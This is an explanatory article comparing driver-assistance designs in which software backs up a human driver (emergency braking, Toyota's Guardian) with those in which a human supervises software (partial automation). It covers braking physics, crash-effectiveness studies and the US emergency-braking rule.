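# Machine backing up human, or human backing up machine: two designs for vehicle automation and what their records show

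## What is the difference between backing up a driver and being backed up by one?

Vehicle automation is the use of software and sensors, such as cameras and radar, to do some or all of the driving. Cars on sale today combine software and a human driver in two ways, and many offer both. In one, the human drives while the software monitors the road and briefly brakes or steers if a crash looks imminent. Automatic emergency braking is an example. In the other, the software steers and controls the speed for miles at a time while the human watches and stays ready to take over, as with Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise.

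The two arrangements have different safety records. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers), Mueller reports that emergency braking combined with a collision warning halves rear-end crashes, while software that steers and holds the speed has shown no clear benefit.

### One stopped car, met twice

If a car has broken down in a motorway lane and comes into view 250 metres ahead, a car approaching at 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) has eight seconds before it reaches it. That figure is realistic. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot on hit emergency and road-maintenance vehicles on highways. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, in the crashes with video, the scene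 would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds.

In the first case, a human drives, with emergency braking in the background. The human has all eight seconds. An attentive driver slows or changes lanes early, and the software does nothing. If the driver is looking at a phone, the software has to detect the stopped car and brake, and it has much less time because it waits until a crash is imminent. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), an international standard for approving these systems, requires a braking demand of at least 5 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car doing 70 mph needs about 98 metres to stop, which is roughly three seconds' travel. Good tyres on a dry road can brake harder, which cuts this to about two seconds. Software that starts braking later than this can still reduce the speed of the impact. The driver should also get a warning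 at least 0.8 seconds before the braking begins, if the software can anticipate the collision that early.

Motorways are hard for this kind of software. The UN standard requires the system to work only up to 60 km/h, and even at that speed it lets a passenger car hit a stationary one at 35 km/h. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) is stricter. It requires emergency braking to operate behind another vehicle at up to 145 km/h (90 mph), and the car must not touch the target in track tests at up to 100 km/h. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, though NHTSA wants to move the deadline to 2031.

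When software steers and holds the speed while the human supervises, the software has the eight seconds. It may well slow down in time, but it may also do nothing. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary objects whenever the car approaches them at 62 mph or more, because the sensors can produce false detections at long range. According to Volvo Cars' owner's manual page *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, if the car ahead moves aside at more than about 30 km/h and reveals a stationary vehicle, the cruise control ignores that vehicle and accelerates to the stored speed, so the driver must brake.

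So the supervising human has to notice both the stopped car and that their own car is not slowing down for it. They have the same eight seconds as before, but they probably use some of that time waiting to see whether the software will react, and they lose all of it if they have stopped watching. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers Autopilot crashes in which the Tesla ran into something in its path. The hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second. This sample includes only crashes, so it can't show how often supervising drivers brake in time, but it does show that a hazard can be in plain view for a long while without the supervisor acting on it.

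### Primary and backstop

The primary is the party, human or machine, that performs the task continuously. The backstop watches the primary and acts only when the primary seems about to fail. With emergency braking, the human is the primary and the software is the backstop. The roles are reversed in a car that steers itself under human supervision. The terms don't imply that either party is more skilled or in charge.

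The main driver-assistance features sort themselves fairly cleanly:

- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes briefly when a collision is imminent and the driver has not done enough. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies* distinguishes a version that adds force when the driver brakes too gently from one that brakes when the driver has not braked at all.
- Lane departure prevention, also called lane keeping assistance, makes a brief steering correction when the car drifts out of its lane. Some systems brake individual wheels to the same end.
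- Adaptive cruise control (ACC) continuously holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead.
- Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane.
- Partial automation is ACC and lane centering working together, while the driver must supervise at all times.

AEB and lane departure prevention are backstops. ACC and lane centering each take over part of the primary's job, and partial automation takes over most of it. The terms "lane keeping" and "lane centering" are easy to confuse. Even NHTSA lists lane keeping assistance with ACC as an example of continuous assistance, although its own definition describes correcting the car only when it is about to leave its lane.

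### Where the SAE levels fit

Most discussion of automated driving uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. It has six levels:

- Level 0, no driving automation. The human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings and momentary help.
- Level 1, driver assistance. Software either steers or controls the speed, as ACC does on its own.
- Level 2, partial driving automation. Software does both at once and the human supervises constantly.
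- Level 3, conditional driving automation. Software does all the driving in certain conditions and the human may look away, but has to take over when the system requests it.
- Level 4, high driving automation. Software drives without any human fallback, but only in certain places or conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis are an example.
- Level 5, full driving automation. The same, everywhere and in all conditions. No such system exists.

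The scale measures only how much sustained driving the software does, so it describes backstops poorly. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes AEB and lane keeping assistance because they intervene only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. (A plain-language chart, PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), puts AEB under Level 0, which has much the same effect.) A car with excellent emergency braking and a car with none are both at Level 0 while their drivers are driving.

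SAE also assigns roles according to the system's design, not the driver's behaviour. In its own example, a driver who stops watching the road with ACC switched on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". So "Level 2" specifies what the human should be doing, and whether they do it is an empirical question.

The human is a backstop at both Level 2 and Level 3, but the two jobs are different. Gill Pratt, then chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, explained the difference in a speech at CES (*TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES*, 2017). At Level 2, the human may get only a second or two of warning before a handover, and must also catch whatever the software misses, with no warning. At Level 3, the system must detect every situation it can't handle, early enough for someone who is reading or texting to get back to the task. At 65 mph a car covers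 roughly 100 feet every second, so giving 15 seconds of notice means detecting trouble about 1,500 feet away. Pratt thought Level 3 might be as hard to build as Level 4. Level 3 remains rare. NHTSA tells car buyers that nothing above Level 2 is on sale, though Mueller records that Mercedes-Benz began offering a Level 3 system to American consumers in the 2024 model year.

### Who drives, who may step in, who has the last word

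Asking who is in control of a car raises at least three questions, which can have different answers: who operates the car continuously, who may intervene, and whose command takes effect when the human and the software disagree.

With AEB, the human drives continuously and the software may brake without the driver's permission. Under the United Nations standard, the driver can interrupt the braking with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. The standard also allows a switch that turns AEB off in advance, provided that using it takes at least two deliberate actions, that it does not work above 10 km/h, and that AEB comes back on whenever the car starts again. NHTSA refused carmakers' requests for such a switch, and its rule bars any manual control whose sole purpose is to deactivate AEB. Until that rule takes effect,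 American drivers can have more freedom to switch AEB off. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates major crashes, found that Ford's drivers could do so even while using BlueCruise hands-free.

With partial automation, the human can also override the system by braking or turning the wheel, but manufacturers' systems respond differently to steering. In tests for IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, a gentle steering adjustment within the lane made Tesla's and GM's systems stop centering the car, whereas Ford's and Nissan's stayed on and let the driver choose the position. A Tesla driver then has to switch the feature back on. NHTSA thought this design could discourage drivers from steering at all, even though they are supposed to be supervising the system.

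The two designs differ in who normally does the driving, but hardly in who has final authority, which formally belongs to the human in both. Someone who dislikes emergency braking because "the machine overrules the driver" and someone who is comfortable with partial automation because "the human stays in charge" are both appealing to final authority.

### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota uses the name Guardian for a concept in which a human drives and software intervenes only when it predicts a crash. It calls fully automated driving Chauffeur.

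In a white paper, Toyota (2020) described Chauffeur as a car that drives "without human oversight or fallback responsibility", similar to SAE Levels 4 and 5. Because Chauffeur has no human backup, "Guardian versus Chauffeur" does not mean "human backed up by machine versus machine backed up by human". Partial automation resembles Chauffeur in that software drives all the time, but it keeps a human in the seat to catch the errors. Toyota gave its planned Level 2 product a third name, Teammate.

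Toyota is partly responsible for the confusion. In the highlights of the 2017 speech, Chauffeur covers "L4 and 5 systems", but in the full transcript it covers "Level 2 through Level 5". In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), it means Levels 4 and 5 only. The Toyota white paper then listed the difficulty of staying alert while monitoring for rare events among the problems facing Chauffeur, although this is a problem only if a person is monitoring. SAE also uses the word in its standard example of a Level 3 feature, the "traffic jam chauffeur", where a human has to take over on request.

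Pratt said in the 2017 speech that the perception and planning software in Guardian and Chauffeur was "basically the same", but that Guardian engages it only when needed, while Chauffeur uses it for the whole of an autonomous drive. Toyota later showed both modes running on one research car with the same sensors and software, in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur*. In Chauffeur mode, the car came up behind a stalled vehicle with another car alongside, slowed to let the other car pass, and then changed lanes around the stalled vehicle. In Guardian mode, a human was driving when the vehicle in front swerved, revealing debris in the road. The software steered around the debris and kept control until the driver could take it back.

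These were staged tests on a closed course, so they offer little evidence of how either mode would handle traffic. But if the same software can serve as primary driver or backstop, as the tests suggest, its ability to perceive and plan doesn't by itself determine which role it should have, and someone has to choose. Pratt called this choice "a perpendicular axis to the levels" in Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy*. Toyota also planned to use Guardian as a backstop for other companies' self-driving software, so the primary driver need not be human.

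It is harder to say whether the driver or the software has final control in Guardian. Toyota writes that the human driver "retains control", but also that the software translates the driver's commands to keep the car inside a safety envelope, the set of vehicle states and control inputs from which a crash can still be avoided. In the 2019 speech, Pratt described a slalom course on which the driver never clips a cone, whatever the input. Taken literally, his description gives the software final control at the edge of the envelope, and the table below follows that reading. The table also treats each system separately, although a car with partial automation usually has AEB as well.

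| System | Who acts continuously? | Who may intervene? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Human | Software, briefly, when a collision is imminent | Human, who can interrupt the braking |
| Guardian (concept) | Human | Software, when it foresees a crash | Software at the edge of the safety envelope, otherwise the human |
| Partial automation (Level 2) | Software, for steering and speed | Human, at any moment and often without warning | Human |
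| Driverless car (Levels 4 and 5, including Chauffeur) | Software | No human has to; a second software system may | Software |

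## How do emergency interventions work, and how many crashes do they prevent?

AEB repeats the same short routine many times a second while the car is moving, and nearly every time the right result is to do nothing. The steps are roughly these:

1. Sensors pick up whatever is ahead. Radar measures the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing. A camera is better at telling a car from a pedestrian or a road sign.
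2. The software tracks each object from one measurement to the next and estimates whether it lies in the car's path. A car parked on the outside of a bend can be straight ahead for a moment without being in the way.
3. The software calculates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a stopped car is 40 metres away and the gap shrinks by 20 metres every second, the time to collision is two seconds.
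4. When the time to collision falls below a threshold, the car warns the driver.
5. If the driver doesn't react, some systems brake gently. This is a second warning, and it takes off a little speed while the situation could still turn out to be harmless.
6. When a crash is imminent, the system brakes as hard as it can.

Mazda's system is fairly typical. *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, IIHS's sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims), describes two generations of it. The first used radar or a laser, plus a camera on some models, to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. The second, introduced in model year 2018, uses a camera that also detects pedestrians. Both give a visual and an audible warning before they brake automatically. If the driver presses the brake pedal, both add force.

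The warning doesn't always give the driver time to respond. A surprised driver commonly needs a second or more to get a foot onto the brake pedal, longer than the 0.8 seconds' notice in the United Nations standard. With a warning that late, the software may already be braking by the time the driver starts to brake.

### Why high speed makes the timing hard

The software should brake early enough to stop, but not so early that it interferes with a driver who has the situation under control. Whether it can do both depends heavily on speed.

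A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. Dividing that distance by v shows that, if a stationary car is blocking the lane, braking can prevent the crash only if it starts at least v/2a seconds before the car would otherwise hit. On a dry road where the car can brake at 9 metres per second squared, that is v/18 seconds, with v in metres per second.

The driver could also steer around the obstacle. Moving sideways by a distance d at a sideways acceleration s takes √(2d/s) seconds, regardless of the car's forward speed. A 2-metre swerve at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds.

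| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 15 m | 0.9 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 1.5 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 120 km/h | 62 m | 1.9 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |

At 60 km/h, the last moment when the software can brake and still stop the car is also the moment when the driver has almost no way left to avoid a crash. The software can wait until then, so its braking will rarely be unwelcome.

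To avoid hitting a stopped car at 120 km/h, the software has to start braking about a second before the driver's last chance to steer around it. During that second, a driver who is about to change lanes can produce almost the same sensor readings as one who hasn't noticed the car. Braking for the driver who is about to change lanes is a false intervention, meaning an automatic action taken when there was no real danger, and braking hard on a motorway carries its own risks.

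The software could instead wait until 0.9 seconds before impact, when steering can no longer avoid the crash either. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 86 km/h instead of 120. That removes nearly half of its kinetic energy, but the crash would still be severe.

These figures are simplified. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, and a swerving car needs an empty lane and has to straighten up afterwards. Both manoeuvres take longer on a wet road. A stationary obstacle is the worst case because the car closes on it at full speed. A car doing 120 km/h behind a lorry doing 90 is closing at only 30 km/h, so it can brake as late as half a second before impact and still avoid a collision. AEB is therefore much better suited to ordinary traffic, where the vehicle ahead is usually moving, than to a broken-down car on the motorway.

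### How to count crashes that didn't happen

Nobody records the crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents, so they can't be counted directly. Comparing cars with and without AEB by crashes per car doesn't work well either, because cars with AEB are newer, their owners may drive more or less than other people, and crash databases don't include mileage.

Researchers usually get around this with a method called quasi-induced exposure. They choose a second type of crash that the feature shouldn't affect and use it as a stand-in for how much each group of cars is on the road. For AEB the usual choice is being hit from behind, since a car's own emergency braking can't do much about the driver following it. An invented example:

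| | Cars with AEB | Cars without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle in front | 600 | 480 |
| Were hit from behind | 1,500 | 600 |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The cars with AEB hit 600 vehicles in front of them and the cars without it hit 480, but the cars with AEB were also hit from behind two and a half times as often, which suggests that they drove far more in traffic. For each time they were hit from behind, the cars with AEB hit 0.4 vehicles in front, compared with 0.8 for the cars without it. The estimated effectiveness of AEB is therefore 50 percent.

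The method depends on the assumption that AEB doesn't change how often a car is hit from behind. Suppose that abrupt automatic braking caused 10 percent more of those crashes. Without that effect, the first group would have had about 1,364 of them instead of 1,500, and the true effectiveness in this example would be 45 percent. The method would overstate AEB's effectiveness if AEB caused such crashes, but it would have to cause a fairly large number of them for the error to matter much.

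The largest studies of this kind come from PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data that the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers, model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched the vehicles' identification numbers to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes, 2.1 million of them in the types of crash the features are meant to prevent.

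In practice the analysts estimate this ratio with logistic regression instead of simply dividing the four numbers, so that they can adjust for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, the weather, the speed limit and the type of vehicle. Newer cars also crash less for reasons other than AEB, but AEB had become so common by model year 2020 that too few cars lacked it to measure the effect of those other reasons. PARTS therefore measured the year-by-year trend among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019, assumed that it continued, and subtracted it from the estimates for later cars. This adjustment seems sensible and lowers the risk of crediting AEB with general progress, but the results for the newest cars depend on it.

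### What AEB achieves

These are the PARTS estimates of how much each feature reduces the relevant crashes, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Feature and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB: hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB: hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
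| Lane departure warning and prevention: running off the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | No significant effect |

Halving a common type of crash is a very large effect for a feature that requires no action from the driver. Every car with AEB in the data also had forward collision warning, so the figure measures the combined effect of both systems. Some of the benefit presumably comes from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves.

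Nearly 90 percent of the "moderate or worse" rear-end crashes in the middle column involved what the police recorded as a suspected minor injury, and the estimate for those alone is 57 percent. The study also can't separate crashes that AEB prevented from crashes that it made milder. A crash that damages a car but would have injured someone without AEB counts as one fewer injury crash.

For serious and fatal injuries, the reduction falls to 41.8 percent. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB systems aren't designed to handle. That fits the braking arithmetic above. Serious and fatal crashes were only about 1 percent of the front-to-rear crashes studied, and the model for estimating the effect on deaths alone was unstable. AEB therefore quite likely saves lives in rear-end crashes, but the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate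 of how many.

AEB has improved, cutting front-to-rear crashes by 45.5 percent among cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 percent among those from 2021 to 2023. The study's summary gives a steeper rise, from 44 to 53 percent, with no explanation for the difference. The estimated reduction in injury crashes also rose, from 49.1 to 58.5 percent, though with less statistical certainty. The benefit was smaller in bad weather, in the dark, and for large pickups and fleet vehicles.

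The reduction for pedestrians and cyclists is much smaller, at 8.5 percent. A person can step into the road less than a second before a car arrives, and darkness makes detection harder, which may explain some of the gap. The estimate may also be out of date for new cars. In May 2026, UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, published a study that matched about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states. GM's pedestrian braking reduced injury crashes with pedestrians by 35 percent, about four times the PARTS figure.

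The GM cars are newer on average and come from one manufacturer, whereas PARTS pooled nine manufacturers' systems going back to 2015. The PARTS estimates were higher for newer cars, but the intervals were too wide to establish a trend. Either pedestrian braking has improved a lot recently or GM's version is unusually good, and these two studies aren't enough to tell which.

The UMTRI and PARTS studies agree closely on rear-end crashes. UMTRI found that AEB cut those with injuries by 57 percent, and PARTS found 55.3 percent. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because GM supplied data for both studies, and both used crashes in which the vehicle was hit from behind as the control.

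### Keeping the car on the road

Lane departure prevention tracks the lane markings with a camera and uses the power steering to correct a drift, unless the indicator is on. Most systems also sound a warning or vibrate the wheel. They work only when the markings are visible and the car is above a minimum speed, which averaged about 36 mph in the 2023 model year.

Systems that prevent lane departures could save more lives than AEB. Rear-end crashes are common but rarely fatal, whereas crashes in which a single vehicle drifted off the road killed 7,279 people in the United States in 2022. However, the measured effect of these systems is much smaller than that of AEB. In the PARTS data, lane departure warning alone made no significant difference. Warning and prevention together reduced road-departure crashes by 5.3 percent, and the reduction was about the same for cars that also had lane centering.

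One likely reason is that people switch the feature off. PARTS, UMTRI and HLDI all had records of the equipment each car left the factory with, but not of whether it was on at the time of the crash. A car therefore counts as equipped even if its owner had disabled lane departure prevention. If only half of drivers left it on, and those drivers were otherwise like the rest, a 5 percent reduction across all equipped cars would mean about 10 percent for the cars in which it was on. This should affect AEB less, because drivers have less reason to turn it off and it often comes back on when the car restarts.

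So these studies estimate the effect of selling cars with a feature, given how people actually treat it. That estimate is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to require the feature, but it is probably too low as a measure of how well the engineering works.

The control crash, being hit from behind, is also a worse match here. It tends to happen in traffic, while cars tend to run off fast rural roads, so it is a rough guide to how much a car is exposed to run-off-road crashes.

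A separate estimate for fatal crashes is more encouraging. Scharber's study for NHTSA, *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (2024), found that models with lane departure prevention were 24 percent less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 42 percent, so the true effect could range from negligible to large.

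The interval is wide because the sample is small. The national database of fatal crashes doesn't record how each car was equipped, so Scharber could use only models on which the feature was either standard or unavailable. That left 3,509 vehicles, of which only 519 were equipped cars that had run off the road. Dividing the raw counts as in the invented table gives a reduction of about 18 percent. Adjusting for differences between drivers, roads and models raises it to 24 percent. When Scharber restricted the sample to straight roads or to rural ones, the estimates barely changed, but the intervals widened enough to include no effect.

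The 24 percent figure may be too high. Cars with lane departure prevention usually have other safety features, which may account for some of the reduction. Women also made up 52 percent of the drivers hit from behind in equipped cars, against 42 percent in the others, and earlier research in New Zealand found that women are hit from behind more often per mile than men. If the same is true in the United States, the method overestimates how much the equipped cars were driven, and so overstates the reduction in crashes. Three earlier studies, covering road-departure crashes of any severity, put the reduction at 8 to 15 percent, and UMTRI found 14 percent for injury crashes in GM vehicles. A figure in that range seems a safer guess than 24 percent.

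### Why insurance claims fall by less

Insurance data offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports or a control crash. Insurers know how many cars they cover and for how long, so HLDI can calculate claims per insured vehicle year. Its Mazda study used about 11 million insured vehicle years.

Mazda sold its features in bundles, each adding to the one before. The basic bundle contained only AEB and forward collision warning. Cars with it had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and 9 percent fewer for injuries to other people, than cars without it. With the fullest bundle, property-damage claims were 39 percent lower. Injury claims were 21 percent lower, but too few cars had that bundle for this result to be statistically significant.

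Most of the gap between the 13 percent drop in claims and the 49 percent drop in the police data probably comes from what each source counts. The 49 percent PARTS figure covers only front-to-rear crashes. Insurers' data don't give the type of crash, so HLDI had to measure the change in all claims, including those that forward-facing AEB can't affect. If front-to-rear crashes accounted for a quarter of property-damage claims (a hypothetical share), a system that prevented half of them would reduce claims by 12.5 percent, so the two results could describe the same performance.

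Most claims are for low-speed car-park knocks, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), and many of those never appear in a police report. The basic Mazda bundle was also an early system, fitted only to cars from model years 2015 to 2018. And when AEB softens an impact without preventing it, the owner can usually still claim for a damaged bumper.

The 39 percent figure needs more caution because it reflects more than better AEB. The fullest bundle was the only one with rear AEB, which brakes at walking pace when the car is about to reverse into something. The figure for the next bundle down, which lacked rear AEB, was 23 percent. From the second bundle upwards, the cars also had adaptive cruise control, which isn't a backup for the driver. The newer bundles also had improved versions of the older features, and HLDI couldn't separate the contributions.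 The 13 percent figure is a better measure of the effect of forward emergency braking by itself.

The study found that claims were less frequent with the basic bundle, but the average claim was about 4 percent more expensive. Sensors behind a bumper are expensive to replace, and AEB is best at preventing slow, cheap crashes, so the remaining crashes cost more on average. For damage to the policyholder's own car, the higher average claim roughly offset the drop in the number of claims.

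### The American requirement and its delay

Almost every new car in the United States has some form of AEB, mostly without any legal requirement. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last part of that pledge, which covered heavier pickups and vans. The pledge set a low performance requirement. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either test or by 5 mph in both, so a car could hit the target at 15 mph in the faster test and still pass.

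NHTSA's rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), requires far more, with no-contact tests at up to 62 mph. Congress ordered a rule of this kind in 2021. FMVSS 127 applies to new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds, and it covers braking for pedestrians as well as vehicles. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the car must detect pedestrians in both darkness and daylight and brake for them at up to 45 mph. The braking has to work at any forward speed above 6.2 mph, according to Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*.

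NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Those 360 lives equal about 1 percent of the 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024. Rear-end crashes are seldom fatal, which may help explain the small share.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one of the pedestrian tests, but refused most of the other requests. The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request. Harris and colleagues reported that it was still on hold in April 2026.

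On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for automatic emergency braking (AEB) by two years, from 2029 to 2031. Small manufacturers, who already had an extra year, would get until 2032. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* nevertheless presents the extension as settled. The agency's reason for the extension is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

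Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers with consumer and public-health organisations, points out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry had more than five years to prepare. But the terms of the 2016 pledge show that a car can have some form of AEB and still fall far short of this standard, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of how close carmakers are to meeting it.

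The hardest part of the rule is probably the no-contact test at 62 mph (100 km/h). In the braking example above, a car at that speed must start braking at full force 1.5 seconds before impact, but the driver could still steer clear until 0.9 seconds before. To pass, the software must therefore brake before it is clear that the driver needs help. NHTSA has asked the public for data on how often AEB brakes unnecessarily and how dangerous unexpected braking is.

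## How would a car that guards its driver share control?

AEB can only brake, so at motorway speed it often acts too early or too late. Toyota wants Guardian to steer and accelerate as well as brake, and to predict what surrounding traffic will do instead of waiting until a collision is imminent. Guardian would also mix its commands with the driver's, whereas AEB either brakes or does nothing.

Toyota Research Institute's transcript of Pratt's 2019 speech describes a closed-course test in which a car pulled out from behind a row of parked vehicles, too suddenly for any car to stop in its lane. Guardian alerted the driver, moved into the next lane, which was clear only briefly, and then moved back to avoid an obstruction ahead. Automatic emergency braking could only have softened the impact. In other cases, a car can avoid a crash by speeding up. In MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver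 Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*, Ryan Eustice, who ran the institute's automated driving work, gave the example of a car about to be hit from the side at a junction.

### Blended envelope control

Toyota calls its way of mixing the two sets of commands "blended envelope control", and took the idea from fighter jets. In a modern fighter, the pilot's stick sends signals to a flight computer, which controls the aircraft's control surfaces. The computer works out thousands of times a second how to do what the pilot wants while keeping the aircraft stable and inside its safety envelope. In Pratt's version for cars, the driver feels fully in control most of the time. As the car nears the edge of the envelope, the software starts to nudge it back, and the nudge grows stronger with no distinct handover of control.

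A car's envelope is harder to compute than a jet's, according to Toyota. Engineers can work out much of an aircraft's envelope in advance, from how fast it can fly and how tightly it can turn. A car's envelope depends on tyre grip and braking, but also on everything nearby and what it will do next. A lane change that is safe on an empty road is unsafe if a motorcycle is coming up alongside. The software therefore has to recalculate the envelope continuously from what its sensors detect and what it predicts. A mistake in either could make it block a safe manoeuvre or allow a dangerous one.

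Toyota based its main argument for Guardian in 2019 on a real crash. The previous summer, one of the institute's Lexus test cars was in the leftmost lane of Interstate 80 in California when a three-car crash happened around it. A human was driving with the automation off and the sensors on, collecting data on the Bay Area's tunnels and bridges. Nobody was hurt. Engineers built a simulation from the recordings, used it to develop Guardian's responses, and restaged the crash on a test track with real vehicles and a soft dummy car. Guardian's best option was to accelerate the car away from the vehicles moving towards it, which might also have left the others more room. Toyota concluded that a future Guardian could have avoided the crash or made it milder.

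That is plausible, and AEB clearly couldn't have done it. But Toyota picked the crash, and its engineers had already used the recording to train the system they were demonstrating. The replay shows that Guardian could find an escape in this crash, but not how often it would find one in crashes it wasn't trained on, or how often it would accelerate when it shouldn't.

### The closest input that is still safe

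Research that Toyota funded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) describes more precisely how such a system could work. In *A Parallel Autonomy System*, Rus and Karaman set out to build a "collision-proof car". In their approach, which they call parallel autonomy, a human drives while a complete self-driving system runs in the background.

*Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest version of the mathematics. At least ten times a second, the software reads the driver's steering and pedals and plans the next nine seconds or so. Among the plans that keep the risk of collision low, it looks for one that starts as close as possible to what the driver is asking for. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then plans again.

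Written out, the software chooses the inputs u₀, u₁, …, uₘ₋₁ that minimise

Σₖ [ β w(tₖ) Jₕ + (1 − w(tₖ)) Jₜ ] Δtₖ

while meeting these conditions at every step k:

- zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, uₖ)
- B(zₖ) ∩ O = ∅
- B(zₖ) ∩ Bᵢ(k, p) = ∅ for every other road user i

The symbols mean:

- zₖ is the car's state at step k: its position, heading, steering angle and speed.
- uₖ is the input at step k: how fast to turn the steering and how hard to accelerate or brake.
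- f is a model of the car that gives the next state from the current state and input.
- B(zₖ) is the patch of ground the car covers. O is everything fixed that it must not touch, including the ground beyond the edges of the road. The symbol ∩ means overlap and ∅ means nothing, so the second condition rules out any overlap between the two.
- Bᵢ(k, p) is the area that road user i might occupy at step k, leaving out places where the probability is below p, the accepted risk. It is an ellipse that grows for later steps, because predictions get worse with time.
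- Jₕ is the penalty for departing from the driver's input. It equals (aₖ − aₕ)² + 2(δₖ − δₕ)², where a is acceleration, δ is steering angle, and the subscript h marks what the human is asking for now.
- Jₜ is the penalty for a poor trajectory. It rises if the car strays from the middle of the lane, turns sharply or needs harsh inputs, and falls if the car makes progress along the road.
- tₖ is the time of step k, measured from now, and Δtₖ is the length of the step.
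- w(t) is a weight that starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after half a second. β is a constant, set to 500, that makes the driver's wishes dominate at first.

The driver's current input shows what the driver wants now, but not in five seconds' time. The software therefore plans as if the driver will hold that input, but gives it rapidly less weight further into the future. With these settings, the weight on the driver's input drops below the weight on the trajectory after about 1.35 seconds. From then on, the plan mostly describes sensible driving along the road.

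The limit p applies to each road user at each step. The risk over a whole journey, with many steps and many vehicles, could be considerably higher than p.

### What happens when the limit binds

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary car, in a single lane with no room to steer around it. The moving car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The driver is pressing the accelerator, asking for an acceleration of +1 metre per second squared.

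Leave out Jₜ for now, so that the software's only aim is to stay close to the driver's input. Every tenth of a second it looks for the acceleration a that is closest to +1 and still leaves the car able to stop. If the gap is d metres, it has to

minimise (a − 1)² subject to (20 + 0.1a)²/16 ≤ d − 2 − 0.005a

The left side of the condition is the car's stopping distance a tenth of a second from now, and the right side is the gap that will remain then. With a = 1, the condition holds whenever the gap is more than about 27.3 metres, so above that distance the driver's command passes through unchanged. At 27 metres the software allows no acceleration. At 26 metres it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and at 25 metres it brakes as hard as it can.

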